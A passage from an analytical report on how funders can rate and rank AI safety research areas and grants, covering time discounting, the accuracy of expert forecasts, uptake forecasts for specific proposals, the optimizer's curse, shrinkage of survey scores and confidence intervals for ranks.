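With the 20% discount, those 58 years of work are worth 2.9 years today, and the result falls to 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

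The full models' time adjustments include the discount, changes in productivity, and the chance of leaving the field. They reduce every estimate, some far more than others.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million before adjusting for time | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high school students) | 340 | 4.7 | 72-fold |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 18,000 | 340 | 53-fold |
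| University student group | 2,800 | 140 | 20-fold |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize competition for researchers) | 5,500 | 390 | 14-fold |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | 47,000 | 3,300 | 14-fold |

Before the adjustments, stipends look more than three times as cost-effective as the prize competition. Afterwards, the competition is slightly ahead, because its participants already do research while most undergraduates are years away from starting. Among the student programmes, the student group, which includes PhD students, comes first if the discount is very high and ties for last if it is very low.

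The absolute numbers deserve little confidence. The documentation describes most inputs as first guesses, and plausible opinions about which topics are relevant could change a result by a factor of 1,000. But anyone who disagrees with the 20% figure can replace it and see how the result changes, which nobody can do with a promise score.

Applying the same 20% discount to projects A and B gives 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 units for A and 10 × 0.8⁶ = 2.62 for B, which is almost exactly the break-even point. At 30%, which the documentation also considers plausible, A is worth 1.96 units and B is worth 1.18. The choice between these two projects therefore depends on the discount rate, which the designers of the discount couldn't settle.

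Analysts should also avoid counting the same delay twice. The 20% annual discount mainly reflects the growth of research fields, and the documentation mentions short timelines only as a further reason for a higher figure. Someone who also thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the critical period begins should apply both, which reduces the value of later work by 36% a year (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). But if their discount already includes their AI timeline, applying the timeline again would make slow projects look much worse than they are.

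### How quickly ratings go out of date

Zabel's objection that estimates in AI safety soon go out of date also applies to AI timelines, which can change faster than anyone can finish a survey. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its model. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

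In August, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines and felt somewhat more confident because three methods had given similar dates. The methods were based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on company revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete. By November, METR had published its report. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then, according to Lifland and colleagues. The agreement between the methods had not protected the forecasters from an error that all three shared.

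AI nearly reached one forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts while the survey was still open. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take humans 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

Impact ratings that depend on timelines can go out of date just as quickly. In the illustrative split of the Summit vote, 34 people with longer timelines averaged −0.46 on misaligned AI, and 25 with shorter timelines averaged +0.30. If 11 of the 34 now expect AGI by 2032 and vote like the shorter-timeline group, the overall average rises from −0.14 to slightly above zero. Nobody has repeated the survey since the METR report, so a funder who cites the −0.14 in late 2026 can't assume that attendees would still vote that way.

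Some ratings still hold when forecasts change. The preference for B holds if the median stays at 2033 or later, but Ruth's preference for A reverses if she raises her probability that the critical period comes after year 6 from 25% to just over 30%. Zvi argues that a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later, and funders can test a ranking the same way by recalculating it with an early and a late timeline. If the order is the same, funders don't need to ask the experts again when forecasts change, though they might need to after new research results or other funders' decisions.

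## Whether expert ratings can be checked against results

Most of the judgments that go into an impact rating can never be checked against results, although AI timelines eventually can be. In other fields, researchers have measured results that experts had predicted. The accuracy of those predictions gives some idea of how far to trust someone who says that one project will do more good than another.

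### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. Discrimination is the ability to tell better options from worse ones, for instance by giving higher probabilities to projects that later succeed.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures, or the reverse. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and 30 meet their goals. Ana gave every grant a 30% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Ben gave a 90% chance to each of the 30 that succeeded and a 60% chance to each of the 70 that failed, so he discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

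The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

Ana: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Ben: 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.255

Ana has the better score, but a funder who can afford only 30 grants should ask Ben, because Ana's probabilities would not help the funder choose. Ben's probabilities are too high, but anyone who knows his record can lower them.

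The ratings in the survey of 105 research areas can't be tested for calibration or discrimination. A mean importance of 4.67 isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with a frequency, and no outcome by a given date would show that it should have been 3. Testing discrimination requires only a ranking of the areas by how much they reduced the risk, but someone would have to find out what that ranking is.

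The tractability ratings come closest to being testable, because the statement specifies two years and about $10 million in extra funding. But most areas won't receive that funding, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't define "significant, measurable advancements", so two people could disagree in 2027 about whether an area had made any. Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong, so their agreement can't replace a test.

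### Predicting how hard people will work

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) is the most detailed test of experts' predictions. Almost 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair of presses. The instructions for the 18 versions of the task differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered money or a donation to charity for points, and others used psychological motivators such as comparisons with other people.

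DellaVigna and Pope told academic experts the average score in three versions of an experiment and asked them to predict it in the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 93 points on average, or about 5% of the typical score. This average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

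Averaging even a few forecasts helped a great deal, but the benefit soon levelled off. The last column of the table shows the errors expected if 30% of the variance of each expert's error were shared with the other experts (ρ = 0.3, as assumed above for AI safety ratings).

| Forecast | Average error in points | Error expected if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 169 | 169 |
| Average of 5 experts | 114 | 112 |
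| Average of 20 experts | 99 | 98 |
| Average of all 208 experts | 93 | 93 |

The fit is close, though the calculation assumes that average errors shrink in proportion to standard deviations. It shows that a shared error of this size (ρ = 0.3) can occur among experts who never discussed their answers, and that an analyst can measure it when the results are known. For AI safety, ρ could be higher or lower, because experts there might share more of their assumptions or fewer.

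The experts also ranked the versions well as a group. A single expert's ranking of the 15 versions typically had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, while the ranking from the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.83. A group of online workers did even better, at 0.95, although many of them guessed far too low for every version and so had larger errors in points than the experts.

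Credentials didn't identify the best forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts who had published on the topic of a version predicted its result no better than those who hadn't. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. But forecasters who were accurate on one version tended to be accurate on others. DellaVigna and Pope used signs like this to pick out the most promising fifth of the students, who beat the academic experts by 15%. The same procedure helped less with the experts, who differed less in ability.

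### Gym visits and flu vaccinations

Experts did much worse at predicting the results of a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many ideas at once. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021), thirty scientists designed four-week programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. Outside judges, including behavioural scientists, failed to predict which would work best. According to Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (2022), the researchers found "no robust correlations" between predicted and actual effects, and the predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic".

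The experts' failure to rank the programmes may be weaker evidence against their judgement than it seems. As Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism*, each judge saw only three of the 53 programmes, so each programme had predictions from about five behavioural practitioners, nine public health academics and 17 laypeople. The averages were so noisy that no programme's predicted effect differed significantly from any other's. The experiment's results were noisy too. With about 1,000 people per programme, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 visits a week or more, and the best programme added just 0.4. Even good judges would have struggled to show skill under these conditions. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues has the same shortage of raters.

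A later megastudy tested 22 text messages that encouraged people to get a flu vaccination. Laypeople and the scientists who had designed the messages predicted how well each one would work. Collins reports that the laypeople's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, while the scientists' predictions had none. Neither group picked the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

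Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed both megastudies, the key-pressing experiment and two other sets of forecasts, with 640 behavioural scientists in all. In four of the five, the forecasts and results have simple averages to compare:

| What the scientists predicted | Number of scientists | Average prediction | Estimated result |
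|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 90 | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people | 24 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect of a "nudge" (a small prompt to change behaviour) in trials by two American nudge units | 237 | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |
| Chance that a published psychology finding replicates | 76 | 54% | 32% |

The scientists were too optimistic every time. Even those who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

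Two of these figures need care. The practitioners' gym prediction is about 15 times the result, although they were the most cautious group in the examples Collins prints and the judges as a whole were only 9.1 times too optimistic. The figures would be consistent if the judges had predicted total visits, including the 1.48 a week that people made without any programme. The practitioners would then have expected about one extra visit, roughly six times the true effect. Collins says that scientists underestimated the effect of the flu messages by about 25%, while Bowen finds that they overestimated it. A few very high predictions may explain the difference, since Bowen's figures imply a typical error of about 8 vaccinations per 100 people.

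Bowen also compared the scientists' forecasts with very simple rules. Predicting that no programme, message or nudge has any effect gave smaller squared errors in all three studies. But a rule that predicts zero for everything can't help anyone choose between options. Its errors were smaller because the scientists' predictions were much too high and varied widely, so the comparison mostly tests how well they judged the size of effects.

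In the key-pressing experiment, a straight line drawn between the three results that experts had already seen predicted the rest about as well as a typical economist. This is a more serious challenge, because the line does rank the paid versions of the task. But Bowen compared the line with individual economists. The average forecast of all 208 was far more accurate than most individual forecasts, so it may still have been more accurate than the line.

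The largest collection of forecasts suggests a similar conclusion. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 100 projects from a website where researchers collect predictions of their results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects have results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

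### How far this carries over to AI safety

If AI safety experts resemble these forecasters, the average of several ratings gives some information about which areas are better but overstates the impact of all of them. If every area were overrated equally, their ranking would not change, but the error would matter to a funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, or deciding whether a project is worth its cost. The survey's respondents chose which fields to rate, and behavioural scientists overestimated how well behavioural science works, so people rating their own field probably exaggerated somewhat.

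The experts' good rankings in the key-pressing experiment are less certain to carry over to AI safety. Those experts knew three results on the same scale before they started, and the versions they ranked differed by a paragraph. AI safety raters have no comparable benchmarks, and they compare areas as different as interpretability and computer security. A funder also shouldn't replace them with online workers. Anyone can imagine how much harder they would press keys for ten cents, but few people can judge whether a method for monitoring AI agents will work.

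Experts may do better in AI safety. DellaVigna and Pope expected that experts could have an edge in settings with more economic or institutional detail, and when they spend more than a few minutes on a forecast. The two forecasting tournaments described in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* offer some support for this. Teams of social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or the general public, but those with expertise in the subject of a prediction were more accurate. However, DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger collection shows no advantage from subject expertise.

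Researchers can also test only certain kinds of work this way. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) note in *A guide to megastudies* that it is easier to randomly assign people to different messages or incentives than to different laws and policies. Much AI safety work is more like a law or policy in this respect. A treaty on AI would happen at most once, and a technique for controlling very advanced systems can't be tested on them until they exist.

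Some inputs to a rating, such as forecasts of AI progress, are checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. An impact rater who makes the same mistake will give too much credit to projects that finish late. However, the finding doesn't show whether experts are right about which projects will succeed or how much a successful one would help.

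### Forecasting uptake instead of impact

Whether other people use a project's work is another input that can be checked. In July 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, compared 18 AI safety proposals on this basis in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. The question for each proposal was whether, by 31 December 2028, a named outside actor will take a costly action that relies on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. Public records must document the action, and a passing citation doesn't count.

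FutureSearch turned this into a specific outcome for each proposal. Its AI forecaster then estimated the probability of that outcome if donations covered none, part or all of the amount requested. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal, and all 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. No human experts gave ratings. The table below shows nine of the 18 proposals, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

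| Proposal | Outcome | Amount requested | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Gain in points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from Europe, Canada or Japan sign its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Evitable | 2 national politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 1.7 |
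| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its methods for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Understanding Trust | 2 safety organisations or researchers adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
| Transluce | 2 AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
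| AI Safety Camp | Safety organisations or researchers adopt 2 of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Timaeus | 2 outside safety organisations or researchers use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 2 official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |

The most useful part of the method is comparing forecasts at different donation levels. A forecast for the funded project alone would mix the effect of the money with whatever made donors like the project. The forecast for no donation allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference between the forecasts estimates the donor's counterfactual effect on uptake.

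Across the 18 proposals, the gain from full funding ranges from 3 to 31 percentage points. ControlAI has the largest gain, but AI Safety Camp gains more than six times as much per dollar. FutureSearch warns against treating the order as a ranking of the proposals by worth, because the outcomes differ in importance and the grants differ in size.

The gain also depends heavily on the target FutureSearch chose, even though the donation would pay for the same campaign whatever the target. ControlAI had about 120 to 130 qualifying signatures, so it needs about as many again to reach 250. The gain would be close to zero if the target were 140, which ControlAI would probably reach without the donation, or 1,000, which it would almost certainly miss even with the money.

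FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake isn't the same as impact. A parliamentarian can sign a statement and then do nothing, and an AI company can adopt a tool that gives it false confidence. Useful work can also fail the test. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* says that many companies and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, and that the main obstacle is getting two of them to say so in an official evaluation. Strict rules about what counts also lower the probability for several other proposals, so the forecasts partly depend on how willing governments and companies are to give credit. The deadline also excludes slow research, as any short time horizon would.

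The forecasts are also uncertain. For three proposals, FutureSearch compared its forecaster with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. FutureSearch's and Claude's probabilities with no donation were 21% and 25% for Transluce, 39% and 55% for ControlAI, and 11% and 28% for the GPAI Policy Lab. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude's estimate without the donation was higher than FutureSearch's estimate with all $2.47 million. An error that affects every donation level equally wouldn't change the gain, but nobody knows whether these errors are equal across levels.

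The forecasts' calibration can be tested at the end of 2028. They imply about 5.9 successes if a donor funds none of the 18 proposals, and 8.5 if the donor funds them all. But 18 proposals are too few for a strong test. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the outcomes independent, chance would often produce anything from three to nine successes without the donations. The estimated gains can't be checked one by one, because each proposal will receive only one level of donation. Checking them would take many similar proposals and a donor willing to fund some of them at random.

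### Ratings with 90% intervals

A rating is easier to check if the rater also gives a range. The Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research papers outside the journal system, asks evaluators for nine ratings, each with a 90% interval. For most of these, the evaluator estimates what percentage of serious recent research in the same area the paper surpasses. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* explains that the interval should reflect both the evaluator's uncertainty and the disagreement they expect among informed experts.

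Most of these intervals can't be tested directly because nobody can observe a paper's true percentile. According to The Unjournal's *A first look at Unjournal's data*, the only rating with an observable answer is the evaluator's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 5, of where the paper will be published.

Counting how often the answer falls inside the intervals tests calibration, but evaluators could pass by giving very wide intervals. A standard score for 90% intervals therefore adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, with lower scores being better. Suppose two evaluators predict the rating of the journal a paper will end up in, one giving 3.0 to 4.5 and the other 3.8 to 4.2. If the journal is rated 4.0, they score 1.5 and 0.4. If it is rated 4.5, the first still scores 1.5, but the second scores 0.4 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.4.

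Funders could ask AI safety raters for similar intervals on questions that will be settled by a set date, such as how many AI companies will name a monitoring tool in their official safety reports by the end of 2028. Funders could then check which raters' intervals contain the right answer as often as the raters said they would. This check would reveal much less about whether those raters know how much the tool lowers the risk of catastrophe.

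### Scoring and weighting experts

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting estimates that limit known errors. One of its best-known forms, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

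If a rater is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. Suppose that out of ten answers, Carla has 1, 4, 5 and 0 in these four ranges, and Dev has 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of Dev's ten intervals then miss the answer.

Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Carla's is 0.68 and Dev's is 0.002. The method multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. Even if Dev's information score is three times Carla's, Carla gets about 99% of the weight. Many versions of the method also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a set minimum.

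There is evidence that weighting experts by their performance on test questions helps. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke set weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted estimates beat a simple average in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. They did better because their intervals were narrower; their calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. DellaVigna and Pope's finding that accuracy on one question predicts accuracy on others also supports weighting, although it suggests that the gain is smaller among experts of similar ability.

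Suitable test questions are hard to find in AI safety. An expert might accurately predict which papers AI companies will cite without knowing which research prevents disasters. Weighting ratings by accuracy on such predictions would give that expert a lot of influence over a question nobody has tested them on. These weights are easier to defend for ratings of uptake or delivery than for ratings of risk reduction.

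The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is less demanding. Experts first research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They then see one another's answers without names, discuss why the estimates differ, and privately estimate again. The analyst averages the second set of estimates.

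Sempere's participants also made a second round of estimates after a discussion, and these were closer together. Including test questions in both rounds would show whether the discussion made their estimates more accurate or only more similar. The key-pressing experiment gives stronger support for averaging the estimates.

The form of the question also affects forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked 106 people to predict the results of three development projects. People who answered on a slider with a wider range gave an average forecast of 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for those with a narrower slider. Almost nobody reached the end of the narrow slider, so its limits seem to have influenced people without blocking the answers they wanted to give. The choice of slider changed the average forecast by more than many of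 the actual results differed from each other. More forecasters wouldn't have corrected this, although DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that 15 to 30 are enough for a precise average in similar projects.

### Looking back at AI safety grants

Funders could also check old ratings by returning to grants made years ago. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, for example, reviews some early grants from a programme that lets chosen experts give away money. In August 2023, four of these experts gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus has since merged into a larger nonprofit, Resolution, which received $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund calls this the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far.

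This is some evidence that the four experts recognised a promising group early. But Manifund published the example while raising money, and it argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because a few big successes produce most of the good. Even if the good is concentrated this way, judging the experts' skill also requires knowing how the other grants turned out. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. Experts with no special insight who backed 201 young projects in a growing field would also see some of them do well.

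The $160 million is also another funder's judgement, so it shows that experts agree over time and that the group grew, but not that its research made AI safer. It is unclear how much of the growth was due to the first $143,000, since another donor might have given the money instead. The merger complicates FutureSearch's forecast for Timaeus, which treats it as a separate group seeking money. FutureSearch says this is no longer true and calls the merger the most important fact for a donor's decision.

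No funder seems to have published an evaluation in 2025 or 2026 that covers all its AI safety grants or a random sample of them. Such an evaluation would need the predictions that grantmakers wrote down when they made the grants, and judges who don't know which grants the experts rated highly. It would also need some rejected applications, because funded projects alone can't show whether the experts turned down better ones. Even then, it would be hard to tell a skilled grantmaker from a lucky one, because great successes are rare. If one project in fifty is a great success, Manifund's 201 projects would include only about four.

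## From scores to a ranking

Funders can rarely check impact ratings against results, but they still have to decide who gets the money. A ranked list makes that decision look easier than it is, because it doesn't show how far apart two adjacent entries scored or whether other raters would have reversed their order.

### Four claims that a higher score might support

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, oversight and monitoring of LLM agents has a promise score of 19.70, and detecting latent capabilities has a score of 18.59. A reader could draw four different conclusions from these scores.

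| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Oversight scored higher than latent capabilities | The two published scores |
| Oversight is probably better | A standard error for each score, and an assumption about errors that raters share |
| Oversight is much better | A scale on which distances mean something, such as estimates of relative value |
| A funder should support oversight first | The cost of each project, what other funders will do, and how much good the next dollar would do |

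The survey establishes the first claim and gives some support to the second. It can't establish the third, because promise scores don't measure amounts of impact.

The fourth claim can fail even if the first three are true. Suppose other donors have already paid for every good project on oversight, while two good projects on latent capabilities have no money. The next grant should then go to latent capabilities. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Zvi (2025) warns that the best opportunities everyone can see are probably already funded, so those still looking for money are often ones other funders passed over. But he also advises against thinking only about what one more dollar would do. If donors give only to organisations whose most valuable work is about to stop, organisations have a reason to put that work at risk.

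### How likely one area is to be better than another

The second claim can be given a probability. For two scores with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Dividing the difference by this number shows how large it is compared with chance variation. For oversight and latent capabilities, whose standard errors are 1.43 and 0.82, the calculation is

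(19.70 − 18.59) ÷ √(1.43² + 0.82²) = 1.11 ÷ 1.65 = 0.67

About 75% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.67 standard deviations above its mean, so there is about a 75% chance that oversight is better. "Better" means only that oversight would still have the higher promise score if the survey had asked a very large number of similar experts. The calculation also assumes that, before the survey, any difference between the two was equally plausible.

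The table adds two pairs. Its last column accounts for errors that raters of the same area share, again with ρ = 0.3.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Chance that the first is better | Chance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating interpretability methods (13th) and evaluation methodology (14th) | 0.10 | 52% | 51% |
| Oversight of LLM agents (4th) and latent capabilities (6th) | 1.11 | 75% | 61% |
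| Latent capabilities (6th) and feature and circuit analysis (60th) | 7.73 | over 99% | 90% |

Shared error matters less if it affects both areas. If raters in both areas overestimate how readily AI companies will adopt new tools, both scores are too high, and most of the error cancels out in the difference between them. The last column is calculated as if none of it cancels out, but an error that favours only one area could still be larger than the column allows for.

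These percentages also take the survey's wording and its two-year period for tractability as given.

The same method can estimate the chance that one option is "much better" than another, if the funder specifies a margin. The chance that oversight is ahead by at least 2 points is about 29%, though no one knows how much risk reduction 2 points represents.

### Why the top score is usually too high

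Even if every score is unbiased, the highest one is probably an overestimate. An area can come first because it is good, because its raters happened to be generous, or both, so choosing the highest score favours areas with generous raters. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

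The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so a funder who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value. If their true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the funder picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation mistake that had made the original disappointments too small, with 0.22 in place of 0.54.

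The option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice, but it is a mistake to expect it to do as much good as its estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse is not that people make bad decisions.

That is true if all the estimates are about equally reliable. If some are much noisier than others, the top option can also be the wrong choice. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice between 30 charitable programmes, half "grounded" and half "speculative". True effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million in both groups, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for grounded programmes and 200 for speculative ones. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but the grounded programme with the highest estimate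 would usually have saved more lives. Always choosing the top-rated grounded programme saved nearly twice as many lives on average as always choosing the top-rated speculative one.

A commenter quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* thought this might apply to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, since the value of the research is far more uncertain. It could also apply to comparisons within AI safety. In the survey, between three and sixteen people rated each area's importance, and an area with three raters is more likely to get an extreme score by chance than one with sixteen.

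### Correcting the survey's scores

The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average of all scores, and moves noisy scores further. Suppose areas' true scores vary around their mean with a standard deviation of τ (tau), and each measured score adds an independent error with a standard error of s. The variance of the measured scores is then τ² + s². A share w of this variance comes from true differences between areas:

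w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

If both the true scores and the errors follow bell curves, the same share of any one score's distance from the mean is real on average. The corrected score is therefore

mean + w × (score − mean)

In titotal's simulation, w is 100² ÷ (100² + 50²) = 0.8 for grounded programmes and 100² ÷ (100² + 200²) = 0.2 for speculative ones. The mean effect in this model is zero, so a speculative programme's estimate must be four times as high as a grounded one's for the two to count as equally good. After this correction, titotal found that the top choice was the better of the two leading programmes about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

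The survey's 76 promise scores have a mean of 13.66 and a variance of 12.9. The formula also requires the typical variance of individual ratings. The published variances run from 0.20 to 2.97, and 1 is a reasonable guess for the other areas. With a rating variance of 1, the squared standard errors of the 76 scores average 5.1. True differences then account for the remaining 7.8 of the variance in scores, so τ is about 2.8, rounded here to 3.

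For the top area, with three raters for importance and four for tractability, s² is 4.25² ÷ 3 + 5² ÷ 4 = 12.3. This gives w = 9 ÷ (9 + 12.3) = 0.42 and a corrected score of

13.66 + 0.42 × (21.25 − 13.66) = 16.9

The table gives the results for seven areas, with ranks among all 76 in brackets.

| Research area | Raters (importance / tractability) | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
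| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 3 / 4 | 21.25 (1st) | 16.9 (3rd) |
| CBRN evaluations | 3 / 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 16.3 (9th) |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 / 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 16.7 (4th) |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 9 / 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 17.7 (1st) |
| Cyber evaluations | 4 / 4 | 19.13 (5th) | 16.3 (8th) |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 16 / 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 17.6 (2nd) |
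| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 / 15 | 17.40 (14th) | 16.6 (6th) |

The top area loses more than 4 points and falls behind latent capabilities, which has a lower published score but four or five times as many raters. Most of the new order is no more reliable than the old one, because the areas from third to ninth place are within 0.6 points of one another.

The change at the top depends on the assumed rating variance. If raters vary less, the scores contain less error, so more of the spread between areas must be real and each score needs less correction. The next table uses unrounded values of τ, recalculated for each assumed variance.

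| Assumed variance of ratings | True spread (τ) | Emergence and scaling | Latent capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.3 | 16.6 |

The two areas swap ranks at a rating variance of about 0.6. The variance could be lower than that for areas near the top, since ratings close to 5 have little room to vary, and the variances for oversight are 0.50 and 0.44. So the survey results don't show which of the two areas is better. They do support the claim that 21.25 is too high, because every row lowers it by nearly 3 points or more.

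Shrinkage also changes the probabilities in the previous section, which came from treating all differences as equally plausible in advance. With τ = 3 and the published variances, the chance that oversight is better than latent capabilities falls from 75% to 59%. Oversight has the higher score but also the larger standard error, so its score moves further towards the mean.

A correction that treats all errors as independent overcorrects if some errors are shared, because an error that raises every area's score equally can't change their order. Shrinking towards the overall mean also assumes that nothing else is known about an area. An analyst with good independent reasons to expect capability forecasting to be valuable should shrink its score towards a higher number, chosen before seeing the ranking.

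Because of such difficulties, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. According to titotal, it instead scrutinises its top options closely and applies separate discounts for weak evidence, such as multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13. titotal is not fully convinced, because a programme that remains very uncertain after this scrutiny could still have an unfair advantage. Applying such a discount and then also shrinking the score may correct twice for the same lucky result.

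### Confidence intervals for ranks

A funder can also ask how far an area's rank might be from the published one. The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a method for this, and *csranks* (2024) describes software that carries it out. To find the possible ranks of one area, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between that area's score and each of the others, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be right at once.
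2. Count the areas that are clearly better, meaning that the whole interval is on their side of zero. The best possible rank is one more than this count.
3. Count the areas that are clearly worse. The worst possible rank is the total number of areas minus this count.

The first step needs wide intervals because it involves 75 comparisons, and each one adds to the chance of an error. A simple, cautious method gives 90% confidence in all 75 together by extending each interval 3.21 standard errors to either side, instead of the usual 1.64.

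With a rating variance of 1, this method implies that the first-ranked area could be anywhere from 1st to about 70th. It is clearly better than only the six or seven lowest-ranked areas. Latent capabilities, which has sixteen raters, could be anywhere from 1st to about 58th. The software uses the data to estimate how wide the intervals must be, and would give somewhat narrower ranges. But its guarantees are only approximate and hold best in large samples, so it is poorly suited to three or four ratings per area. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) shows how to get exact guarantees in small samples for counts in categories, such as the number of voters who choose each party.

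The survey is still useful despite these ranges, because a funder seldom needs an exact rank. For example, the same software can list every area that might belong in the top 15. An area is left off that list only if at least 15 others are clearly better. The lowest-ranked area, optimization and loss landscape analysis, is left off, so a funder can be confident that similar experts would not put it in the top 15.

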